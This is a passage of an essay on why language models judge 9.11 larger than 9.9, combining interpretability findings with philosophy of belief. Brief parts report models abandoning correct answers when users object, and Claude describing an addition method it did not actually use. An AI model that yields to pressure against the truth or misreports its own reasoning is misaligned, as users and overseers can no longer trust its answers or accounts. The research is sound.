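For each question whose answer was Yes, the researchers swapped the numbers to make a matching question whose answer was No. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the Yes run into the No run and measured how far this moved the model towards Yes. A score of 0 means no movement, and a score of 1 means that copying that one head produced the whole difference between the two runs.

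In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 scored 0.37 and 0.20, while the next highest scored 0.07. The hidden states did not clearly separate the Yes and No questions going into this layer but did coming out, so the comparison seems to happen largely there. Other Qwen models had a similar arrangement.

Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B worked differently. In Llama, the Yes questions were already separate from the No questions by layer 13, before the highest-scoring head in layer 15. No small group of heads seemed to be responsible, so Bhardia and colleagues think the comparison is spread across many parts of the model.

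These results don't support a division between even and odd heads. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in Llama-3-8B, five have even numbers and five have odd, and none is in layer 10. The comparison isn't exact, because Sandoval used the later Llama-3.1 and asked about decimals. The effect of prompt format may also pass through layer 10 before the model compares the numbers in later layers.

The scores also make the eight-head threshold less plausible. A sharp threshold isn't surprising in itself, because if each head moves the model some distance towards the right answer, the answer will flip suddenly once the total is large enough. But for any eight of the sixteen heads to work and any seven to fail, the seven strongest together must have less effect than the eight weakest, which is possible only if all sixteen have almost the same effect. In every model that Bhardia and colleagues tested,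 some heads had several times the effect of others.

### Which accounts can be true together

Most of these accounts are compatible because they concern different steps. Llama could represent the 11 in 9.11 as two digits and then read them as tens and units, which would lead it to judge 9.11 larger than 9.9. It could do this more often in one prompt format than in another, which would explain why the error comes and goes.

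A model's answer may also depend on several cues that favour different numbers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tested Qwen3-4B on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, and compared two formulas for predicting how strongly the model favoured each answer. The first formula, based on the true difference in length, accounted for 69% of the variation overall but only 2% when the lengths were close. The second used only which number was larger and which unit was larger, and accounted for 82% overall and 76% for the close pairs. When the lengths are close, the model seems to weigh these cues instead of converting both lengths to the same unit.

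The same could happen with 9.9 and 9.11. Let *s* again be the score for the shorter number minus the score for the longer one, and suppose that

*s* = *p* − *w* + *f*

where *p* is the support for 9.9 from place value, *w* is the support for 9.11 from the whole-number reading, and *f* is the effect of the prompt format. If *p* is 2, *w* is 2.5 and *f* is 0, then *s* is −0.5 and the model answers 9.11. Switching off neurons that lower *w* by 1 would correct the answer, and so would a new format that raises *f* to 1. Both repairs would work, and neither would prove that it had removed the only cause. The numbers are invented, but Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, describe something similar when models fail to balance parentheses, with faulty mechanisms overshadowing sound ones.

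Some of the accounts conflict when applied to the same answer. If a model works out that 9.9 is larger but loses this result in its last layers, the whole-number reading didn't produce the comparison. An example in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) counts against a late loss in at least one case. Before answering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8, and its final answer followed from this mistake. Qwen models receive 11 as two separate digits, so the example also shows that a model can read .11 as a whole number without a single token for 11.

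Different models may also make the mistake for different reasons. Gemma's preference for Yes can't explain why Llama answers 9.11 when asked which number is bigger. Within Llama, the format effect and the Bible-verse neurons could be two steps in one process, with the format affecting attention in layer 10 and the neurons responding in later layers. Repeating Sandoval's repair while recording those neurons would help test this. The two findings would probably be connected if the neurons became less active as the answer changed, but if their activity stayed the same, the format would be affecting the answer by another route.

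## Whether the model believes that 9.11 is larger

If a friend insisted that 9.11 was larger than 9.9, most of us would conclude that the friend had a false belief about decimals. This is a **belief-level account**, which explains and predicts behaviour from what someone believes, wants and infers. Explanations involving digit codes, attention heads and Bible-verse neurons instead describe how a model produces its answer. It's less clear that the models of 2024 had a false belief about decimals, because they sometimes gave the right answer, usually dropped the wrong one when users objected, and could contradict it within a single reply.

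### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the **physical stance**, you predict its behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. For Llama, this would mean calculating the currents in the chips it runs on, which is possible in principle but impractical.

From the **design stance**, you ignore the physical details and assume the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

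From the **intentional stance**, you treat the system as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. Most people predict a chess computer this way. They expect it not to take your knight because it knows that doing so would lose it a rook, which it wants to keep.

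Transluce's neuron experiment is closest to the design stance, since it explains an answer by what the parts of the model do. The match isn't exact, because nobody decided what Llama's neurons should do. In a Stanford talk on the work of Lindsey and colleagues, Joshua Batson of Anthropic described language models as "grown, not built". Developers choose the architecture and the training text, and researchers have to find out what design training produced.

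Dennett holds that a system is fully a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and across many situations, and that nobody has to find the belief inside it. Stich points out in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, a reprint of a 1981 paper) that on this view, when we describe a system's beliefs, we claim almost nothing about its inner workings. Two machines with quite different programs could have all the same beliefs. If Dennett is right, finding Bible-verse neurons can't by itself settle what Llama believes about 9.11.

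Dennett's rule for the intentional stance is to attribute to a system all the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its goals. Llama's training text must have explained decimals many times, and a chat model's purpose includes answering correctly, so the rule predicts that Llama will answer 9.9, but it answered 9.11.

Dennett accepts that people have false beliefs, but thinks each one needs a special explanation of its origin. For example, a trick of the light, together with many true beliefs about bars, stools and what snakes look like, may lead someone to believe there is a snake on a barstool. An account that attributes the 9.11 error to a false belief needs to explain where that belief came from.

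### Tests of belief

A single wrong answer is poor evidence of a belief, since people also misspeak, guess and mishear. Three further kinds of evidence usually count:

- The answer is stable. Someone who believes that 9.11 is larger should give the same answer when the question has different wording but the same meaning.
- The person draws fitting inferences, for example that 9.9 minus 9.11 is negative.
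- The belief affects other behaviour. Someone who needs the longer of two ropes should choose the one of 9.11 metres over the one of 9.9 metres.

These tests all check whether one belief can explain several different things. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes that talk of beliefs is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise seem to have nothing in common. This would rule out attributing beliefs to thermostats, which Dennett is willing to describe as believing that a room has reached the right temperature. It would also rule out attributing to a model a belief about 9.11 that explained only its answer to one question.

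A different approach is to look for the belief inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for when an internal representation counts as belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is generally right about matters on which the model should be well informed.
- Coherence: it fits together logically, so "9.11 is larger than 9.9" and "9.9 is larger than 9.11" don't both register as true.
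- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, so that whatever marks a claim about decimals as true also marks a claim about capital cities as true.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein cite experiments that show the limits of applying any of these criteria alone. Accuracy, for example, is not enough by itself. Yuchi and colleagues' probes recovered the right order of two numbers far more often than the models answered correctly, but nobody tested whether the models used that information.

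Switching off the Bible-verse neurons changes the model's answers, so the model does use them. But a neuron that is active on verse references doesn't represent the claim that 9.11 is larger, or any other claim that could be true or false, so it can't be a belief. No one seems to have published a search for a representation of "9.11 is larger than 9.9" that meets all four criteria, so the evidence about belief is still mostly behavioural.

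### How the models' answers changed

ChatGPT did better with 13.80 than with 13.8, although the two are the same number. A schoolchild who follows the whole-number rule would do the same, because 80 is more than 11 and 8 is not, so what looks like a failure of the stability test is consistent with a stable belief in that rule. If the model accepted that 13.8 equals 13.80 and still answered 13.11, that would count against such a belief. Sixth Tone doesn't mention asking ChatGPT whether the two are equal.

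The "seemingly random" replies are harder to reconcile with a firm belief, though part of the randomness comes from how chatbots choose tokens. A model that gives "11" a probability of 73% answers 9.11 in about 73% of conversations, whereas a person who was 73% sure of 9.11 and wanted to be right would give that answer every time. A chatbot's answers can therefore vary without anything inside it changing, and a better test of stability is whether the probabilities stay the same when the question is reworded.

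By that measure, the best-documented case is gpt-5-chat-latest, which nearly always failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11 when the prompt was on three lines but did much better when it was on one. This suggests that the errors did not come from a belief about decimals, since such a belief would not depend on line breaks.

TechNode reports that ChatGPT and Kimi both answered wrongly at first, but correctly after users specified that they meant "in terms of numerical value". The models may have first taken the question to be about something else. But users usually clarify a question when they haven't got the answer they wanted, so the models could also infer from the clarification that their first answer was wrong. With only two numbers to choose from, that is enough to identify the right one. Including the phrase in the first message of a new conversation would distinguish between these two interpretations.

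The same problem affects the results of open challenges. When Yicai's reporters objected to the wrong answers, most of the models acknowledged a mistake and gave the right one. If a person did this, it would suggest that they had known the right answer all along. A challenge can work this way because, as Jago (2006) explains in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, anyone who accepts a set of claims is committed to what follows from them, even if they haven't noticed it. Someone who agrees that 9.9 is 90 hundredths more than 9, and that 9.11 is 11 hundredths more, is committed to 9.9 being larger. If we point this out, we expect them to change their answer or give up one of the claims.

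But the model has to be responding to its own commitments, not just to the objection. A chat model that tends to agree with users would also change its answer, whether it was right or wrong. The test lacks a control that challenges the models that answered 9.9. This control matters because in the United Nations University test, GPT-5 dropped a correct solution after a wrong one appeared in the same session, even though no one had argued for the wrong one.

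ChatGPT wrote to Karpathy that 9.11 was bigger, then explained in the same reply, without being challenged, why 9.11 was smaller. On his next attempt, it wrote that 9.9 might look larger but still concluded that 9.9 was smaller.

Batson's talk on the research by Lindsey and colleagues includes a similar case. On February 29, 2024, someone asked Claude what day tomorrow would be. Claude answered March 1, then added that 2024 was not a leap year and so February 29 was not a valid date. Later in the reply, it correctly gave 2028 as the next leap year after 2024. Batson described this as a mix of correct facts and correct reasoning that the model then disregarded.

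The evidence on inferences is just as mixed. GPT-5 solved 10.9 = x + 10.11 and answered −0.21. The negative sign fits a belief that 10.11 is larger, but the size of the answer does not. Someone who compares 9 with 11 as whole numbers should get a difference of 2, and so an answer like −0.2 or −0.02. The digits in −0.21 make sense only if the solver treats 10.9 as 10.90, and anyone who does that consistently will see that 10.9 is larger.

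### What the models' reasons are worth

Chatbots in 2024 readily gave reasons for their answers. In one reply, ChatGPT ranked 13.11 above 13.8 because it "has a higher value when comparing the digits after the decimal point". This is close to a standard statement of the whole-number rule. If it describes how ChatGPT reached the answer, it is strong evidence of a false belief about decimals.

Anthropic's research gives a good reason to doubt such descriptions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the total at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Claude answered 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

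When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add because training rewarded it for predicting the right digits, and that it separately learned to explain addition from text in which people explain how they add.

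The finding means that a fluent and plausible account of a calculation can be wrong even when the answer is right and there is no obvious reason for deception. It concerns one kind of sum in one model, and the tracing relied on an approximate copy of that model, so it doesn't mean that every explanation from a chatbot is wrong.

This makes a model's stated reasons weaker evidence both for and against the belief that 9.11 is larger. ChatGPT's remark about the digits after the decimal point could describe the comparison it made, or it could be what a person would write to defend the answer 13.11. Similarly, a model that answered 9.9 and explained place value may not have used place value to reach its answer.

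Yicai's results fit this. The models that answered correctly tended to give similar reasons, while the reasons from those that answered wrongly varied widely. Sixth Tone also got differing reasons from ChatGPT alone, which is stronger evidence because different models could each have their own false belief. If a single mistaken rule caused ChatGPT's errors, and ChatGPT could report it, ChatGPT should have kept giving the same reason.

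A stated reason is stronger evidence of what the model believes when it comes before the answer, as it did when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared .11 with .8. But the model could have been preparing its answer before it wrote the reason. A researcher could check this by replacing the written comparison with the correct one and seeing whether the final answer changes.

### The wrong change at the lemonade stand

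Philosophers argued about errors like this long before chatbots made them. Stich describes a neighbourhood boy who sells him lemonade and gives him two cents too little in change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

It is hard to say what belief, if any, explains the boy's mistake. Suppose the lemonade costs 10 cents, Stich pays with a quarter, and the boy gives him 13 cents back. He would make this mistake if he believed that a quarter is worth 23 cents, that the lemonade costs 12 cents, that 25 minus 10 is 13, or that the coins in his hand add up to 15. He may also have no such belief and have just lost count.

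Stich uses the case against Dennett, who had written that explanations from the intentional stance cannot in principle predict lapses. In Dennett's view, when someone stops behaving rationally, we first look for unusual beliefs or wants, and if that fails, we stop explaining the behaviour by beliefs and fall back on the design or physical stance. Stich thinks people don't do this with ordinary mistakes. He argues that we can coherently describe a man who has miscalculated his bank balance, and that the description is still about what the man believes and infers.

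Jago summarizes Dennett's reply, using a newspaper vendor in place of the boy. If the vendor gave the wrong change through a genuine mistake, caused by a miscalculation or a brief malfunction in the brain, there is nothing to explain in terms of beliefs and desires. The error was irrational, so we shouldn't look for rational reasons behind it.

Jago accepts this for the case of the wrong change but not for every mistake. A chess player who misses a winning sequence also falls short of perfect rationality, but may be able to explain sensibly afterwards that there wasn't time to look far enough ahead. The dispute is still open, and Datteri (2026) describes it without taking a side.

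Neither philosopher thinks that the boy has a strange belief about quarters. They disagree about whether "he's bad at sums" is still a belief-level explanation. Stich would count it as one, so on his approach "Llama is bad at comparing decimals" could be one too, as long as Llama is enough like us to have beliefs. Dennett thinks that a genuine lapse can't be explained at the level of beliefs and has to be explained by how the system's parts work.

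### Four verdicts

There are four main answers to whether a model believed that 9.11 was larger. It may have had a false belief about decimals, or a true belief about something else, such as versions or verses. It may have known better and slipped, or it may have had no definite belief. A few further questions would help to decide between the first three:

| Question | False belief about decimals | Belief about versions or verses | Slip |
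|---|---|---|---|
| Are 9.9 and 9.90 the same number? | no | yes | yes |
| Which rope is longer, 9.9 m or 9.11 m? | 9.11 m | 9.9 m | usually 9.9 m |
| Which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, in many wordings? | 9.11 | 9.11, unless the wording rules out versions and verses | usually 9.9 |

If a model has no definite belief, its answers won't consistently match any column, and they will change with details unrelated to the numbers.

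The simplest answer is that the models had a false belief about decimals, as many children do. This would explain why the errors favoured 9.11, why 13.80 was easier than 13.8, and why ChatGPT mentioned the digits after the decimal point. The main evidence against it is that models could use decimals correctly in harder problems and sometimes got this question right. Llama also got just over half of Transluce's questions right, although the whole-number rule gives the wrong answer to all of them.

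A more charitable verdict is that the model has a **true belief about something else**. It would be right that verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9, and its only mistake would be about what the user was asking. This account traces the error to things that are true, as Dennett requires when explaining a false belief. The neuron experiment and the effect of the phrase "in terms of numerical value" both give it some support.

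However, ChatGPT's explanation referred to a decimal point and a higher value, and nobody describes verses that way. The failed equations are an even bigger problem, because although a model might compare two verses or two software versions, 5.9 = x + 5.11 makes sense only if 5.9 and 5.11 are numbers.

In a letter about Dennett's work, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1986) argued that a machine's behaviour rarely fits more than one set of beliefs, and that the examples where it does depend on some symmetry in the problem. The question about 9.9 and 9.11 is one of these cases, because every reading of the numbers except the decimal one makes 9.11 larger.

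If a mathematician gave the wrong answer, most people would assume it was a **slip**. One of Stich's examples is an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly. The astronaut may have miscalculated and so have a false belief about the right setting, or he may know that an asteroid is pulling on the craft but forget to take it into account. A model that can explain place value and still answers 9.11 resembles the astronaut who forgot. The corrections models make after a challenge also seem to fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence, for the reasons already given.

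A slip is an exception to what someone normally does, but Llama was wrong on nearly half of Transluce's questions, and gpt-5-chat-latest was wrong on nearly every attempt at its equation. At those rates, there is little reason to treat the right answers as what the model really thinks and the wrong ones as slips.

Llama probably has no definite belief about which number is larger. It was right about as often as it was wrong on questions that all test the same rule. Even if that average comes from one format it always gets right and another it always gets wrong, its answers would then depend on the format, which shouldn't affect a belief about numbers.

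Dennett argues that language often forces people to be more exact than their beliefs and wishes are, which is one reason such a system can still appear to have a firm opinion. A customer who asks for some baked beans doesn't have a number in mind, and would be baffled if the waiter asked how many. Similarly, almost any direct reply to "Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?" has to name one of the two numbers. The reply looks equally confident whether the model's scores favoured that number by a wide margin or hardly at all.

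In a review of Dennett's work, Stich summarizes Dennett's more general view that the idea of a single precise content for every belief is "a philosopher's myth". Stich's own theory leads to a similar conclusion about Llama for a different reason. He thinks that when we say someone believes something, we are saying that they are in a state similar to the one we would be in if we sincerely said it. The similarity depends partly on the inferences that the state leads to. We can easily describe a child who puts 9.11 above 9.9 in this way, because we can imagine making the same mistake and acting on it. It is much harder to imagine sincerely stating that 9.11 is bigger and, in the next sentence, explaining why it's smaller.

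This verdict may set the standard for belief too high. People's answers also depend on how a question is put. French pupils who nearly always compared single pairs of decimals correctly made far more mistakes when the same kind of pair was part of a long list. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy argued that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that demanding an exact definition that covers every possible case destroys them for no good reason. It can be useful to say that Llama knows 11 is more than 9, or that Matthew is a book of the Bible, even if there is no fact about what it believes when someone asks about 9.11.

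The answer can also differ between models. gpt-5-chat-latest failed so regularly that a false belief is a reasonable first guess, but that guess becomes less reasonable once the line breaks are removed. Yicai recorded eight chatbots as wrong, but the published reports contain too few answers from each to choose between the four possibilities.

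## Whether an account of beliefs could have predicted the finding

If Llama has no definite belief about 9.11, it may be a mistake to explain its answers by beliefs at all. The neuron experiment suggests an argument for this view:

1. Neurons associated with Bible verses and dates contribute to the error.
2. Nothing about the model's beliefs or reasoning would have led anyone to expect this.
3. So belief-level accounts miss something real about the model's behaviour.

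If the argument is correct, knowing what a model believes, wants and infers isn't enough to predict when it will fail, even on a primary-school question.

The claim that certain neurons contribute to the error is sound for neurons related to the Bible, although it's unclear how they contribute. The evidence for neurons related to dates is weak, but the argument holds without them because the role of the Bible neurons is surprising enough by itself.

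The claim about what anyone would have expected needs more care, because people could have foreseen some of the findings and not others.

### What a belief-level account could have foreseen

A fair test starts from what people knew in the summer of 2024, when they had seen the wrong answers but Transluce had not yet published its experiment. Someone could then have explained the answers by saying that the models believed the whole-number rule, as many children do, or that they mistook the numbers for software versions.

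| Finding | Could a belief-level account have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| Models favour 9.11 over 9.9 | yes |
| Models do better when both numbers have equally many digits after the point | yes |
| Version numbers are a possible source of confusion | yes, people had already guessed this |
| Bible-verse neurons matter more than phone-version neurons | no |
| Switching off 500 neurons removes nearly half of the errors | no |
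| Llama fails in two prompt formats and succeeds in a third | no |
| Llama gets 55% of Transluce's questions right | no |

An account of beliefs could have predicted which mistakes a model would make if it made any, but not whether it would make them. The whole-number rule correctly predicts the direction of the error. Researchers had described the same mistake in French pupils in 1981, so a maths teacher could have listed the pairs of numbers that would cause trouble. But the teacher would first have had to suspect that a program able to solve much harder problems had a schoolchild's misconception. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system the relevant truths available to it, and that would have led the teacher to expect the right answer.

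Someone listing everything that people number in this way might have included Bible verses. But a person who hears the question about 9.11 doesn't start thinking about verses, and nothing about the model's beliefs suggests that they should matter more than software.

It's less clear that a belief-level account should have to predict the effect of switching off 500 neurons. If a surgeon removed a small piece of someone's brain, we couldn't use a full list of that person's beliefs to predict what would happen next, and few people would count this against explaining behaviour by beliefs. Ordinary users don't switch neurons off, so the effect isn't part of the behaviour that a belief-level account is meant to predict. It matters here only if it reveals something about the answers the model gives when nobody interferes.

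Prompt format is a better example of a failure, because users do write prompts in different formats. A belief about decimals gives no reason to expect Llama to get a comparison right in one of Sandoval's formats and wrong in the other two. His paper has serious inconsistencies, but line breaks had a similar effect on gpt-5-chat-latest, so the problem doesn't depend on his results alone.

### Why no single belief gives 55%

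If Llama had followed one rule throughout Transluce's test, it would have had one of these scores:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Place value, or the fraction rule | 100% |
| Month.day dates where possible, otherwise place value | 40% |
| Day.month dates where possible, otherwise place value | 25% |
| Whole numbers, versions or verses | 0% |

The two scores for dates come from counting the pairs. With the month first, the model would get the 192 possible dates wrong and the other 128 pairs right. With the day first, 240 pairs could be dates, all except those with a number ending in .13, because there is no 13th month.

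None of these scores is close to 55%. Uncertainty about place value doesn't explain a score of 55% either, because someone who was 55% sure of it and wanted to be right would use it every time and score 100%.

A defender of beliefs could reply that Llama has both rules and uses place value on a share *q* of the questions and the whole-number rule on the rest. Its accuracy would then be

*q* × 100% + (1 − *q*) × 0%

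so *q* has to be 55%. With the Bible-verse neurons off, *q* rises to 76%. This fits the results, but it would have fitted any score from 0% to 100%, so it doesn't predict one.

To make a prediction, the account has to specify in advance which rule applies to which questions. This is possible with people, since a teacher can expect pupils to make more mistakes on long lists than on single pairs. A similar account of Llama could start from its scores for each of the two prompt templates and for each whole number from 1 to 20.

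### A competent character that gives the wrong answer

Another option is to keep talking about beliefs but attribute them to something other than the model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats inconsistent behaviour as a key objection to attributing coherent mental states to a running model. It also discusses evidence that some of the characters a model plays, such as the helpful assistant, are stable enough for researchers to identify and tell apart.

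In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a detailed version of this idea. In their view, a base model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, because predicting what people write requires some model of what those people know and want. Further training then refines one character, a helpful and knowledgeable Assistant. They argue that it is sensible to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in novels, even though attributing them to the model may be a mistake.

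Marks and colleagues' account clearly predicts that a model playing a competent assistant will answer 9.9, because such an assistant knows that 9.9 is larger. They accept that the 9.11 error seems to conflict with this prediction, and they list it alongside miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

Marks and colleagues reply with the example of a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to make a mistake, may believe the claim, or may be unable to write a more knowledgeable character. The author may also have a hidden purpose, such as passing a coded message to readers. Only this last explanation would count against Marks and colleagues' account, and they think the strange mistakes of AI assistants usually have more ordinary causes. They suggest that the underlying model's limited abilities distort its portrayal of the Assistant.

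This may be right about "strawberry", where the model probably doesn't know how many r's the word has. It fits 9.11 less well, because 2024 models got the comparison right in some wordings and used decimals correctly in harder problems. This suggests that the error came from failing to apply knowledge rather than lacking it.

Marks and colleagues also mention "buggy" behaviour, which fits better. But no description of the Assistant's beliefs would reveal a bug in the model. They ask whether we would "ever be surprised by how the AI assistant behaved" if we fully understood the Assistant. If a bug caused the 9.11 error, that error would still surprise us.

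Sandoval's results with different formats raise another difficulty. The chat format's markers introduce the Assistant, so Llama should arguably do best there. But it compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly in the chat format and correctly in the plain format, which has no such markers. Llama also failed in the Q&A format, which has no chat markers either, so the presence of the Assistant can't be the whole explanation. This evidence comes from only one pair of numbers.

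The character account is better at explaining replies that contradict themselves, like ChatGPT's about 9.11. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that the sum was correct, replied that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model portrays the Assistant both as someone who answers No to simple maths questions, perhaps expecting a trick, and as someone who knows arithmetic. But a character with contradictory traits could give either answer, so this explanation, like a mixture of two rules, doesn't predict which one the model will give.

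The account would be easier to test if researchers had Llama write two scenes, one in which a maths teacher compares 9.9 with 9.11 and one in which a confused ten-year-old does. If the model can compare the decimals but portrays the Assistant badly, the teacher should be right more often than the Assistant. None of the characters should be reliably right if the model can't make the comparison.

### Whether the neuron account avoids beliefs

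Saying that the model took the number for a Bible verse comes close to saying what the model believes. Someone who takes a stranger for a cousin falsely believes that the stranger is their cousin, and may sensibly wave as a result.

That gives supporters of belief-level accounts a good reply to the argument. If the Bible-verse neurons work by making Llama read 9.11 as a verse, a belief-level account can describe the error, and the experiment is evidence about which belief caused it. If the neurons work in some other way, such as by favouring longer numbers, a belief-level account misses the cause. The argument would then still hold, but its most striking detail, the Bible, may have little to do with the error beyond appearing in the neurons' descriptions.

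This reply is weak because a suitable belief is easy to find after seeing the neurons. Someone who has read about the rupee neurons in the comment on *Introducing Transluce* could explain that Llama counted no "rs" in "berry" because it was looking for rupees. This explanation is unlikely to occur to anyone who hasn't seen those neurons.

An explanation doesn't predict a result if it could be adapted to any result. If switching off the gravity neurons had corrected the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11, someone might also have explained that by suggesting that the model took 9.8 to be a physical constant and so didn't treat it as a number to compare.

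Meng and colleagues didn't predict the Bible's role from Llama's neurons either. They had no theory of the neurons that implied it, and they were surprised to learn of it when Monitor displayed the cluster. If failing to predict the Bible's role counts against belief-level accounts, then it also counts against the understanding of the neurons that anyone had at the time.

After examining one question, Meng and colleagues predicted that switching off certain neurons would help on hundreds of other pairs, and it did. Belief-level accounts have no comparable success, but Meng and colleagues did not predict which questions the model would get wrong with all its neurons on. The verse reading does make predictions about these ordinary answers, but at least one seems to fail, since Llama got 8.7 and 8.12 right in Sandoval's tests.

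Sandoval's test of his first hypothesis shows that an internal difference between failing and working formats may not explain the error. He suspected that the prompt format's words and markers took up attention the model needed for the question. They received 75.6% of layer 10's attention in the failing formats and 59.4% in the working one, which seemed to support this. But the error persisted when he varied the share between 40% and 60%.

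The argument's conclusion is therefore only partly right. Belief-level accounts leave out causes of the model's answers, as does any account that ignores its inner workings. But they miss something about its behaviour only if we can predict answers from its neurons that we can't predict from its beliefs.

### Predicting errors from the training data

People can also predict a model's behavior without looking inside it or attributing beliefs to it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the task that a system developed to perform, and gives an example from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, while scrub jays depend much less on stored seeds. Someone who knew only this could have predicted that nutcrackers would do better on tests of spatial memory, and they do.

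Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of Internet text. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that this should affect their answers even on tasks with one correct answer, where the frequency of a piece of text shouldn't matter. They predicted that models would do better when the task, the correct answer or the input was common or probable in such text, and then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Both models are now old, but the results show that the approach can work. These are some of the scores for GPT-4:

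| Task | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | the variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher | the input | 21% | 11% |

Some of GPT-4's mistakes on numbers resemble the 9.11 error. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed with 7/5 and 31 instead. When asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a more common number in text.

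McCoy and colleagues didn't test 9.11, but their approach suggests how the error could arise. Suppose place value alone would make a model twice as likely to answer 9.9 as 9.11, but 9.11 is three times as common in its training text. If the two effects multiply, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of 9.11, and the model is wrong 60% of the time. These ratios are invented, but anyone with access to a model's training text could count how often each string appears.

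Someone who considered the training text might also have expected the Bible to matter. The text contains many passages in which something numbered 9.11 comes after something numbered 9.9, and anyone listing their sources would have good reason to include the Bible, which has about 31,000 numbered verses that people have quoted for centuries. So someone could have raised the possibility without looking inside the model. But the list would also include manuals, laws and software, and it wouldn't show which of them mattered most. If it counted only references written with a point rather than a colon, the Bible might rank well below software.

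Researchers could test this approach on Transluce's own pairs. If Llama tends to choose common strings, it should make more mistakes when the longer number is common, as 9.11 probably is, than when it is rare, as 17.13 probably is. A fixed belief in the whole-number rule predicts no such difference. Each whole number from 1 to 20 accounts for 64 of the 1,280 queries, which is enough to detect a large difference.

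McCoy and colleagues considered only the first stage of training. They left out the further training that produces a chat model because it is much shorter and they expected it to have less influence. This is a limitation because the models that judged 9.11 larger than 9.9 in 2024 had been through both stages.

### Whether internal analysis predicts answers to new questions

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that understanding a model's internals may allow us to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data, but that failures on such data are hard to detect with current methods. Two earlier studies had some success under controlled conditions.

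Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to judge strings of parentheses. The training strings were compatible with two rules:

- Under the counting rule, a string is correct if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- Under the nesting rule, it must also never have more closing than opening parentheses at any point, reading from the left.

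Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get nearly everything right with either rule. A new string such as "())(" shows which rule the model learned, because the string has two parentheses of each kind but in the wrong order.

A model or a child might compare decimals by place value or by treating the digits after the point as a whole number. Only pairs for which the two methods give different answers, such as 9.9 and 9.11, can show which one the model or child is using.

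Li and colleagues used only the ordinary strings to look for attention heads that distinguished the positions where closing parentheses had so far outnumbered opening ones. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the rule.

The researchers then removed these patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. Models whose heads consistently focused on violations of the nesting rule became worse at applying it. Models whose heads switched focus depending on how the string ended became better at applying it, so those heads had been hindering the rule that their presence predicted. In a second experiment, on turning English statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted which rule a model would follow, but removing it made almost no difference.

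The Bible-verse neurons could therefore cause many of Llama's mistakes even if their activity doesn't reliably predict which questions it will get wrong. The activity of other neurons could predict those mistakes well without causing any of them.

Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist. They judge an account of a model by how well it predicts, even if it doesn't describe the true mechanism, and they connect this with Dennett's approach to beliefs. By that standard, an account based on beliefs is as good as one based on neurons if it predicts equally well.

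Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which of a single model's answers would be right. One of their tasks asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether an item cost between two amounts. To answer correctly, the model has to check the price against both limits and combine the results. The researchers' best method works roughly as follows:

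1. On familiar questions, find the part of the model's internal activity that contains the result of such a check.
2. For a new question, copy this part into runs on familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often those runs then produce the answer that the copied result implies. If they seldom do, the model's answer to the new question is probably wrong.

One test of the method replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The task stayed the same, but the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The table compares three ways of predicting which answers were right. Each score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

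| Method | Familiar prompts | New currency |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Copying the internal result | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on familiar prompts but did much worse when the currency changed. The performance of the method based on copying dropped far less. Across five tasks, it did best on eight of ten such changes.

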